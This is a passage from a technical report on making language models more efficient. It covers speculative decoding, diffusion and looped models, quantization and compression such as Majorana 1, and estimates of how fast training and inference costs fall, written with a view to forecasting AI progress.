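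| Users | DFlash, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | DFlash, Qwen3-Coder-30B, programming | DFlash, Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | EAGLE-3, Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1× | 3.5× | 2.4× | 1.9× |
| 4 | 4.5× | 3.0× | 2.2× | 1.6× |
| 8 | 4.5× | 3.2× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| 16 | 3.9× | 3.2× | 1.8× | 0.9× |
| 32 | 2.8× | 3.1× | 1.6× | 0.6× |

The speedup shrinks as the number of users grows, because checking draft tokens that are then rejected also takes arithmetic. EAGLE-3 with 60 draft tokens ends up slower than no drafting, though with 10 it breaks even at 32 users. Qwen3-Coder-30B keeps nearly all of its speedup, probably because it is a mixture of experts with only about 3 billion active weights, which leaves the hardware with spare arithmetic capacity even at 32 users.

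Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DScale* that checking drafted tokens took 83% of the chip's working time with 16 users. DFlash checks 16 positions per user in each round, but on average only about 6 of them add to the text. DScale predicts how many tokens of each draft will be accepted and checks half as many positions in total. Together with better use of the chip, this raised throughput by 44% to 49% over DFlash with 8 to 32 users.

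The drafter does worse on long documents. One trained on texts of up to 4,000 tokens gained 4.5 tokens per check when summarizing short reports, but only 2.1 at 32,000 tokens. Brief extra training on 1,600 long examples raised the gain at 32,000 tokens to 3.6.

Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion can draft tokens and check them with the same weights, so it needs no second model. Fu and colleagues report 5.99 tokens per pass for this mode with the 8-billion-parameter model, but they seem to count a draft and its check as one pass. On another set of tests, they report 6.8 tokens per round of drafting and checking, or 3.4 per pass. The measured speedup on a GB200 was 3.3x, or 4.0x with better-optimized code. For heavy traffic, they recommend the plain autoregressive mode.

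Drafting weakens the case for generating text by diffusion alone. Gemma 4's built-in drafting gains only 1.4 tokens per pass, so DiffusionGemma's 4.8-fold advantage is over a rather weak baseline. If a DFlash drafter sped up Gemma 4 by 2.6 to 3.5 times, as it did for Qwen3-Coder-30B with one user, Gemma 4 would reach roughly 530 to 710 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma would then be two to three times as fast, with lower scores. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different chips and tasks, but better drafting fairly clearly narrows DiffusionGemma's lead. A forecaster who credits diffusion with a sevenfold speedup overstates its advantage, because autoregressive models can get a large part of that speedup without losing quality.

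### Learning more from scarce text

Diffusion might also help with training if good text runs out before computation does. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same limited text. The autoregressive models did better at first, including near the amount of training that is normally compute-optimal. With more repetition, they soon stopped improving and began to overfit, while the diffusion models kept improving and eventually reached a lower loss and better results on downstream tasks.

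A plausible reason is that masking creates many different prediction tasks from one text. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it, so its task is the same every time it returns to a sentence. A diffusion model has a new set of masked tokens to predict each time, and a 20-token sentence has about a million possible sets.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) agrees that diffusion models gain more from repeated data but disputes the cause. It attributes most of the gain to hiding random tokens from the model, which developers can also do in autoregressive training. In its experiments, autoregressive models matched or beat diffusion models on repeated data when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small. A developer short of text could therefore add these standard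 techniques instead of switching to diffusion.

Whichever method performs better, training on repeated text reduces the need for new data but uses more computation, because each repetition takes as much computation as a pass over new text. Diffusion models also learn less from each pass, since on average only half of the tokens are masked and the model isn't trained to predict the others. This is a disadvantage when new text is plentiful, and Fu and colleagues note that diffusion models have typically needed substantially more data than autoregressive ones to perform equally well. Diffusion's advantage on repeated text therefore matters to a forecast only if developers run short of useful data while they still have computation to spare, and only to the extent that the advantage remains over a well-regularized autoregressive model.

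## Whether the gains multiply when techniques are combined

Developers can combine smaller weights, loops and parallel text generation in one model, since each changes a different part of it. Multiplying their reported gains is usually wrong, however. For example, weights 3.6 times smaller and text generation five times faster do not usually make a model 18 times as efficient. The gains may be in different resources, the second technique may relieve a bottleneck that the first has already removed, and errors from one may make the other work worse.

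### Working out a combined speed

Inkling 2 Mini, the looped model, has 3.4 billion active weights but reads 5.4 billion per token, because it runs some of its layers three times. On a machine that moves 614 GB per second, the bandwidth behind Thinking Machines Lab's speed charts, one user gets a maximum of

tokens per second = 614 ÷ (5.4 × bits per weight ÷ 8)

| Bits per weight | Data read per token | Reading time | Maximum tokens per second |
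|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.8 GB | 17.6 ms | 57 |
| 4.5 (NVFP4) | 3.0 GB | 4.9 ms | about 200 |
| 1.716 | 1.2 GB | 1.9 ms | about 530 |

In this calculation the effects multiply. Looping raises the number of weight reads by about 60%, smaller weights shrink each read, and neither changes the other's factor. But the formula counts only weight reads. If attention, the KV cache and the choice of the next token take another 5 milliseconds per token, the speed rises from 44 to 145 tokens per second, a gain of 3.3 times instead of 9.3. Real overheads can be larger. Bonsai 2 27B takes about 21 milliseconds per token on Apple's M5 Max, and reading its weights accounts for only about 10 of them.

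Diffusion gains much less from small weights, because it has already put the idle arithmetic units to work. Take a dense model with 27 billion weights on an H100. Reading the weights takes 16.1 milliseconds at 16 bits and 1.7 at 1.716 bits. The arithmetic for one token takes almost no time, but for a block of 256 positions it takes 14.0 milliseconds, and smaller weights don't reduce that, because the chip expands them to 16 bits before multiplying. If the diffusion model fixes 20 tokens per pass, as DiffusionGemma does, the maximum speeds are:

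| Tokens per second | 16-bit weights | 1.716-bit weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 62 | 579 | 9.3× |
| Diffusion, 256 positions | 1,240 | 1,430 | 1.15× |

Multiplying the two speedup factors gives a predicted combined speedup of 186 times, but the correct figure is 23 times. Diffusion's speed advantage over generating one token at a time falls from 20 times to 2.5 times.

The best block size also changes. A block of 32 positions needs only 1.7 milliseconds of arithmetic, so it keeps nearly all of the ninefold gain. At about 3 tokens per pass, roughly what NVIDIA measured with blocks of that size, it would reach about 1,700 tokens per second. That would make it faster than the larger block, although at 16 bits it is less than a sixth as fast. Large blocks would keep more of the gain on a chip that also calculates in the smaller format, as Blackwell does with 4-bit numbers.

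### Loops inside a diffusion model

*Looped Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines looping, which runs some layers more than once, with masked diffusion, which trains a model to fill in hidden tokens. The model, LoopMDM, has 170 million weights in 12 layers and runs the second and third layers up to 12 times. The number of loops varies at random during training, so an average training step takes about 1.9 times as much computation as one without loops. Even so, LoopMDM reached the final loss of an ordinary model of the same size with 2.3 to 3.3 times less training computation, depending on the dataset. *Looped Uniform Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports savings of 2.7 to 3.3 times for models that start from random tokens instead of masks.

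These savings are surprisingly large, since plain looping made autoregressive models slightly worse at equal computation in tests by Schwethelm and colleagues. Diffusion models may gain more because extra loops give the positions they fill in together more chances to exchange information beforehand. Lee and colleagues found that masked positions attend more to one another as the number of loops rises. They also trained a one-layer model to fill in Sudoku puzzles strictly from left to right. On one puzzle, it made 24 errors with one loop, 7 with two and none with three.

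The choice of baseline probably accounts for some of the saving too. On the two collections with longer texts, the ordinary model trained on roughly 3,000 tokens per weight. By then a small model improves very slowly, and a developer with that much computation would train a larger one. Lee and colleagues did compare LoopMDM with a deeper model on school mathematics. A 14-layer looped model beat an ordinary model of the same size by 8.5 points. It beat a 21-layer model, which takes about the same computation per training step, by only 3.4 points, and it used 16 loops to do so. That meant 44 layer applications per denoising pass, compared with 21 for the deeper model. With 8 loops, or 28 layer applications, its lead over the deeper model was 2.7 points.

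The gain also depends on which layers loop. In a shorter experiment at equal training computation, looping two layers lowered the loss from 3.80 to 3.73, while looping all 12 raised it to 3.93.

Training savings don't carry over to running the model. With 12 loops, each denoising pass takes 34 layer applications instead of 12. The looped model needed only 256 passes to write text of about the same quality as the ordinary model did in 512, measured by how predictable the text was to another model, but it used about 40% more arithmetic. Stopping the loop once the internal state settled cut the average to about five loops, or about 20 layer applications per pass, with almost no loss of accuracy (41.3% against 41.4%). The remaining extra arithmetic is a drawback for a diffusion model, which relies on spare arithmetic capacity to gain speed.

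LoopMTP, which combines loops with the prediction of several future tokens, similarly requires extra computation. Shomali and colleagues report that, in both training and use, it needs 2.5 times as much computation as an unlooped model of the same size when it makes three passes, and 7 times as much when it makes nine.

### A diffusion-style sampler for a looped model

Combining the two ideas the other way round works better for speed. Huginn, the looped model with 3.5 billion weights, normally runs its looped layers 32 times before it starts on the next token. Geiping, Yang and Su (2025), in *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models*, let it start much sooner:

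1. After four passes, the sampler turns the unfinished internal state into a provisional token.
2. It adds the next position and runs four more passes on both positions together.
3. It keeps adding positions, with up to 128 in progress at once, each at a different stage.
4. When the state at the earliest position changes by less than 3% between passes, the sampler fixes that token and moves its keys and values to the cache.

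If an early guess changes, the later positions adjust, because every pass takes in the current text again. The method needs no retraining. Geiping and colleagues compared it with ordinary generation and with a tuned form of speculative decoding, in which Huginn drafts tokens with a few passes and checks them with all 32:

| Test | Ordinary | Speculative decoding | Diffusion-style sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
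| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.8%, 36 tokens/s | 42.8%, 70 tokens/s | 42.1%, 157 tokens/s |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 17.6%, 6 tokens/s | 17.8%, 13 tokens/s | 18.0%, 30 tokens/s |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.6%, 14 tokens/s | 20.1%, 28 tokens/s | 20.1%, 65 tokens/s |
| MBPP (programming) | 31.6%, 15 tokens/s | 30.6%, 32 tokens/s | 31.0%, 70 tokens/s |

The sampler is 4.4 to 4.8 times as fast as ordinary generation and about 2.3 times as fast as speculative decoding. It works well with looping, which fetches the same weights repeatedly, because it uses each fetch for many tokens.

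The speedup mostly recovers time lost to looping, since Huginn needs 132 layer applications per token. By Geiping and colleagues' formula, the sampler needs at least 21% more arithmetic than ordinary generation, because it runs the opening and closing layers every four passes instead of once per token. All the tests had a single user, and the gain would shrink on a busy chip. Smaller weights would also speed up this sampler less than they speed up ordinary generation, for the same reason as in diffusion.

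### Whether rounding errors build up

*LoopQ* (2026) argues that quantization might do more damage in a looped model than in an ordinary one, because a looped model uses the same rounded weights on every pass. An error in an early pass changes the input to every later pass and may grow.

Kolawole, Jim and colleagues (2026), in *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope*, tested this on 33 models, mostly small puzzle solvers, and found that it depends on whether the loop settles. A loop settles if its internal state changes less and less from pass to pass. Suppose that rounding adds an error of 1% on each pass, and that each pass also shrinks the existing error to 90% of its size. The total error is 3.4% after 4 passes and 9.7% after 32, and it never exceeds 10%. In general,

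largest total error = new error per pass ÷ (1 − share that survives each pass)

If all of the old error survives, there is no limit, and the total reaches 32% after 32 passes.

Both accounts can therefore be right. Errors grow over the first few passes and then level off if the loop settles, but at low precision the model can settle on the wrong answer. With 3-bit weights, Huginn solved 3% of school mathematics problems, against 42% at full precision. Running the last 16 of its 32 passes at full precision raised this to 40%. In the puzzle solvers, 8-bit weights for the final passes worked just as well.

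Ouro, which normally runs four passes, doesn't settle, and its results were erratic. With 4-bit weights, the 2.6-billion-weight version's score fell only from 81% to 78%, but the 1.4-billion-weight version's score fell from 73% to 7%. Each language-model score comes from 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

Where the error enters the loop also matters. Most layers add a correction to the existing state, so much of the old state passes through unchanged. Huginn also has an adapter that, at the start of each pass, replaces the entire state with a mix of that state and the original input. Li (2026), in *Quantizing Looped Transformers*, rounded only this adapter to 4 bits, and the model's top predictions matched the unrounded model's just 10.5% of the time. Rounding the loop's 16 other matrices instead kept agreement at 87.9%.

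Ordinary calibration can miss inputs that a looped model's weights receive after the first pass. In Li's tests, GPTQ calibrated only on first-pass inputs did worse than plain rounding on five of nine looped models. Calibrating GPTQ on inputs from all the passes beat both methods on all nine models and restored Huginn's 16-bit accuracy.

These failures are mostly avoidable, but an engineer who applies a standard recipe to a looped model may run into them. The speed gain also remains smaller than the memory gain. *LoopQuant* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 4-bit weights and mostly 4-bit activations to cut the memory of Ouro-2.6B by 65%, or 2.9 times, and made generation 1.7 times as fast.

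There is less evidence on quantized diffusion models. *DLLMQuant* (2025) tracked the error in a quantized version of LLaDA, an early diffusion language model, and describes it as growing geometrically over the denoising steps. Much of the error came from a single multiplication inside attention, and leaving it unquantized reduced the growth considerably. *STaR-Quant* (2026) reports that quantization methods designed for autoregressive models clearly degrade diffusion models, especially when they round activations as well as weights.

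Text generation probably limits slow drift because, when the sampler fixes the correct token, the next pass starts from that exact token, without the small numerical error behind the prediction. But if rounding makes the sampler choose a wrong token, a basic masked model can't change it, and every later prediction depends on it. *FAIR-Calib* (2026) designs its calibration around these irreversible choices. Models that can revise their tokens, such as DiffusionGemma, may handle these errors better.

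### Majorana 1

Majorana 1 combines looping with much heavier compression. According to Syzygy Research's model card, *Majorana 1*, the company compressed the 26.07 billion text weights of Inkling 2 Mini from 18.89 GB to 5.59 GB, or 1.716 bits per weight. This is a 3.4-fold reduction, because the original already averages 5.8 bits per weight. Relative to 16-bit weights, it would be ninefold. The image-processing part and the optional drafter add 0.64 GB each.

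The model card doesn't list the weights as ternary or describe the compression method. A ternary format with a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights would take at least about 1.71 bits per weight, which is consistent with the model's size. But a mixture of other formats could also produce that size, so the result is not clear evidence for ternary methods.

Syzygy Research ran both models on 15 benchmarks with the same software and settings. These are four of the eleven shorter tests, followed by all four agentic ones:

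| Test | Original | Majorana 1 | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 98.20 | 98.00 | 99.8% |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 90.93 | 89.84 | 98.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 94.58 | 91.67 | 96.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 67.99 | 65.48 | 96.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 79.01 | 76.54 | 96.9% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 26.85 | 26.00 | 96.8% |
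| AutomationBench (office automation) | 58.92 | 55.63 | 94.4% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 40.19 | 36.45 | 90.7% |

Majorana 1 keeps an average of 98.7% of the original model's score on the eleven shorter tests and 94.7% on the four agentic ones. Bonsai 2 also lost the most on long tasks, but its loss was far larger. On DeepSWE, Majorana 1 keeps about nine-tenths of the original's score, while Bonsai 2 kept none. Combining very small weights with three passes through the same layers evidently doesn't have to ruin performance on long tasks.

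The exact size of the agentic loss is uncertain. The gap is only four successes on each of DeepSWE (43 against 39 of 107 tasks), Terminal-Bench (128 against 124 of 162 trials) and τ³-Banking (127 against 123 of 473 conversations). Chance could easily produce any one of these gaps. Some loss is likely because all four agentic scores fell, but 90.7% is a rough estimate.

High retention on the shorter tests partly reflects how easy they are. The original model scores above 90% on eight of the eleven, which leaves little room for a loss to show. On AIME 2025, the share of wrong answers rose by about half, from 5.4% to 8.3%, yet retention was still 96.9%. For three agentic scores, Syzygy also excluded any runs or tasks that either model failed to complete. If compression makes the model get stuck more often, this exclusion would hide some of the damage.

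The bigger problem is that a user who follows the published instructions runs a model larger than 5.59 GB. A program first decodes the packed weights into a standard checkpoint, which is then loaded by vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The card doesn't list the size of the decoded text weights, but they would take 52 GB at 16 bits and about 15 GB if they all used NVFP4. The card's text doesn't include speed or memory use.

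PrismML's binary Bonsai model takes up about 54 GB unpacked, compared with 3.9 GB in its native format. The model's page, *1-bit Bonsai 27B*, recommends the native version because all the benefits come from the format. In that format, with software written for it, the model generates 44 tokens per second on an M5 Pro laptop.

Other compressed versions of Inkling 2 Mini already run in less memory, since the program llama.cpp can use them without unpacking them first. Unsloth's *Inkling 2 Mini* guide lists 9 GB of memory for its "1-bit" version, 10 to 11 GB for the 2-bit version and 17 to 18 GB for the recommended 4-bit version. For now, Majorana 1 mainly saves download time and disk space. Reaching its theoretical 530 tokens per second would require software that reads the packed weights directly.

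## How fast efficiency has been improving

Language models were getting cheaper to train and run every year well before companies sold looped models or ternary weights, so a forecaster has to compare a new technique with this existing rate of improvement. Published estimates of the rate range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year, mostly because they measure different things. Some measure the computation needed to train a model, and others measure the price of using one. Estimates also differ because the cost of matching an existing model falls much faster than the cost of surpassing the best one.

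### Training computation for the same loss

The most familiar figure, about threefold a year, comes from fairly old models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights N and training tokens D, and let each weight and token count for more as the years pass:

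loss = A ÷ (N × e^(g × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(h × t))^β

Here t is time in years, g and h are the yearly rates of improvement, and the other letters are fitted constants. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so better methods increase effective compute at a yearly rate of g + h. For example, if weights became twice as effective every 14 months and data every 21 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months on the same chips.

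The fitted doubling time was also 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The computation needed to reach a given loss therefore fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the formula treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, although some clearly have better methods and data than others. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI concedes in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this assumption could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold. The essay also uses updated data to give a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and chains of thought.

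### A common scale for benchmarks

Benchmarks are closer to what people use models for, but most of them last only a year or two before the best models score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared through other models that were run on benchmarks from both sets. On this scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

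Part of that gain came from larger training runs. To separate the two causes, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models share a recipe and differ mainly in computation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The slope averaged 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

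The estimate of k comes from only 12 models and depends heavily on which are used. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Estimating k from all models with known training computation lowers it to about threefold. That is probably too low, because newer models tend to use both more computation and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to computation.

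### The price of a fixed score

Neither of these estimates shows whether a finished model has become cheaper to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured that by calculating what it cost to run whole benchmarks. They multiplied the tokens each model used by archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. This matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but use a great many tokens. They then fitted

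ln(price of the benchmark) = constant + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly price change at a fixed score. The main analysis kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

For graduate-level science and competition mathematics, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The average for software engineering was similar, but it came from only 21 data points and was too uncertain to rule out no progress. On the science test, the yearly fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the weakest models to 31-fold for the strongest.

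Competition, cheaper hardware and better methods all lower prices. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which should have thin profit margins because anyone can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3-fold a year, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the science figure as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

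Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns against taking the match with the threefold estimate for training as confirmation, because one number concerns training and the other concerns use, so they could easily have differed.

### Price estimates from late 2026

Newer price estimates disagree even more. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling 13-fold a year. Two months later, Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate ranged from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold a year, depending on how measurement error and suspect benchmarks were treated. Zhu's main index did not fall from January to July 2026.

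Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for completing tasks at a fixed level of performance, while Zhu's index uses 21,024 listed prices from across the market to estimate what sellers charge for a given capability. If a $1 model matches the quality of a $10 model from a year earlier, and the other models on sale have improved somewhat at unchanged prices, someone who needs only the old quality now pays a tenth as much. Zhu's index falls much less, because it values improvements at their market price, and a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost only about 1.75 times as much.

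Differences in method do not explain the whole gap. When Zhu also followed the cheapest models above a fixed capability level, their price per token fell only 1.6-fold or 2.3-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's data go back to 2023, when prices may have been falling faster, and include savings from models that need fewer tokens per task. Zhu could not establish any fall in price per task, but had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the price fell about 7-fold a year, or 21-fold when the most-used models were given more weight.

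Tracking the price of the cheapest adequate model is the better way to estimate when a particular task will become affordable. But the 13-fold rate may not continue, since prices were flat in the first half of 2026. Earlier work by Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, so there is probably no single rate.

### Catching up with an existing model

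The highest estimates for training come from measuring how soon later models match earlier ones with less computation. A December 2025 analysis, which Epoch AI includes in its list of estimates, divided a combined benchmark index into five-point steps and tracked the smallest training run that had reached each step at each point in time, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction in training computation was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold.

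These slopes are erratic because each depends on only a handful of models. At one step of the index, the reduction was 30,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues used much the same method on their common scale and found a median of about 10-fold a year, with individual values from 2 to 400. They also describe how the method can go badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation. Compounding that monthly reduction over a year gives 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

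One critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result. Their developers had made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so almost any later model of equal quality would look like a breakthrough. Removing both models lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the results varied too widely for the method to be reliable. The analyst and the critic nevertheless made similar forecasts for the following year. The analyst expected a 20-fold reduction in the computation needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and the critic expected about 13-fold.

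Such rates can be accurate even if the frontier advances much more slowly, because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable and can often train on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capability with 3% of the teacher's training computation. Whoever trains the student model does save computation, but the 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher.

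The best model in the world has no stronger model to learn from, so the compute saved in matching an existing model can overstate progress at the frontier. Suppose a company trains the best model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later a rival matches it with 5 × 10²⁴, which is 20 times less. If methods at the frontier improved threefold over that year, the first company could use another 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ the year before, rather than the 2 × 10²⁷ that a 20-fold improvement would imply.

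Longer answers inflate catch-up rates further. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, with roughly a tenth of the training computation, a rate of about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to inference, and in the December 2025 analysis it cost more to run than the older one.

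### Gains that grow with scale

A steady trend can also come from very few inventions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without individual changes, such as newer optimizers and ways of encoding a token's position. Most changes saved less than half the computation. Combined with the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the changes gave a 7.9-fold efficiency gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

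The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so the researchers extrapolated their results to the budgets of 2023. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |

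The first two account for 88% of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute in larger training runs. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress would be about 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved in a decade.

Two invented data points show how this can mislead a forecaster. Suppose a new design replaces an old one and never changes afterwards:

| Year | Typical training run | Saving compared with the old design |
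|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10²² FLOP | 10-fold |
| 2024 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 40-fold |

Measured against the old design, efficiency rose fourfold between 2020 and 2024, although nobody invented anything in that period. Extending that trend gives a 160-fold saving in 2028. If training runs stay at 10²⁴ FLOP, the saving will stay at 40-fold, a quarter of the forecast. If runs grow another hundredfold, the saving will reach 160-fold, but only because someone paid for the larger runs. A forecaster who multiplies the efficiency trend by the growth in computation has to assume that both continue together.

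The choice of baseline matters just as much. The researchers calculate that the efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM. Compared with a dense transformer, its advantage stays constant at twofold, so the yearly rate is zero.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million weights and the LSTM results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computation. The two big changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the difference in scaling by 25% either way, but the totals are much less certain. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With a fixed budget,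 they might instead have found ways to get more out of small ones.

The gain from looping may also grow with scale, since the savings in *SMELT* rose with the training budget, but a forecaster should treat that trend with the same caution.

### Better data

Epoch AI's best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including reinforcement learning, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho points out that at this rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large.

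Data could explain much of the rest. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, which Epoch AI's essay builds on. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. They now select pages carefully, generate text with other models and pay for material aimed at particular skills. All of this raises benchmark scores without any change to the model, so the usual estimates count the gains as algorithmic progress. But Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were starting to contribute more, including reinforcement learning, a new optimizer and changes to attention.

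The most direct test is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and the newest model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Using both reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate gains.

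This is strong evidence that data matters in small models, but weaker evidence that it matters in large ones. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to help small models most, since they have little room for useless text. Some model improvements mostly help large models instead, because they keep very large runs stable, and their benefit hardly shows at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The benchmarks were also fairly easy, and different tests would reward different data. Most of the collections are selected from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving a fixed archive forever. If synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute, this source of progress could slow.

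Byrnes applies a similar breakdown to nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's benchmark performance. Training it costs about $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, a reduction of about 600-fold. Byrnes suggests this split:

| Source | Possible share of the saving |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6-fold |
| Better learning algorithms | 5-fold |
| Code and settings that suit the hardware | 2.5-fold |
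| Better data | 8-fold |

The split is a guess, and Byrnes has never trained a language model, but the total is still a useful check. Excluding hardware, it leaves a 100-fold gain over seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. That is close to the 2.1-fold estimate from Gundlach and colleagues and well below 10-fold.

### How much the four techniques contributed

Quantization, ternary weights, looping and diffusion can explain very little of the measured improvement in training efficiency. Most of these estimates count FLOP, and a 4-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, so quantization does not lower the count. Ternary weights leave training FLOP about the same, and diffusion usually needs more training. Looping can reduce FLOP, but the best evidence for it and the commercial models that use it date from 2026, after most of the data was collected. Even the largest saving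 in *SMELT*'s fitted results, 1.22-fold, equals about two months of progress at threefold a year.

Price estimates do register savings on inference:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Could include savings from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | training FLOP for the same loss | 2.7-fold | looping |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | training FLOP for the same capability | 6-fold | looping |
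| Patel and Han | training FLOP for the same score | 1.57-fold | none, given the recipes tested |
| Gundlach and colleagues | price of the same score | 5- to 10-fold | all four |
| Epoch AI | price of the same task | 13-fold | all four |
| Zhu | price per token for the same capability | 1.7-fold | all four |

Of the four, quantization is the only one that was in wide use early enough to matter much. In Erdil's model of a data centre, moving from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cut the cost per token about threefold. The price data of Gundlach and colleagues cover 18 months, over which a gain of 3.22-fold a year compounds to 5.8-fold. If every provider had moved from 16-bit to 4-bit weights in that period, quantization would account for about 60% of that progress on a logarithmic scale. This is an upper bound, and the true share is almost certainly much smaller, because many providers probably used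 8-bit weights at the start and some had not reached 4 bits by the end.

More recent figures also suggest that inference is improving faster than raw computation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining 1.8-fold increase probably includes some quantization, along with faster memory and better serving software.

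Quantization can't sustain threefold annual progress for long. Byrnes classes it with optimizations that have a ceiling, since storing a weight takes at least one bit unless developers discard some weights or compress them jointly. Going from NVFP4 to ternary weights would shrink a model by another factor of 2.6, while five years of progress at that rate would require a factor of 243. Byrnes thinks inference costs are falling mainly because of distillation, which improves small models whenever developers have a better large model to train them from.

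Byrnes notes that it is easy to count the gain from quantization twice. NVIDIA rates the GB200 as four times faster in 4-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. If a forecast of computing capacity uses the 4-bit rating, it already includes the gain from 4-bit training, and adding that gain again as an efficiency improvement would count it twice. Similarly, the historical rate of efficiency improvement already includes a series of one-off savings, so a new technique speeds up progress only if it saves more, or arrives sooner, than the improvements that would have happened anyway.

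## Turning an efficiency gain into a forecast

The effect of an efficiency gain on a forecast depends on how fast AI is already improving. The leading developers' methods and computing budgets together improve more than tenfold a year, so a one-off tripling of training efficiency brings a given capability forward by only about five months. The effect of cheaper inference on timing is harder to estimate because it depends on what developers do with the savings. Either kind of gain may also already be included in the trend the forecaster is extending.

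### From a multiplier to months

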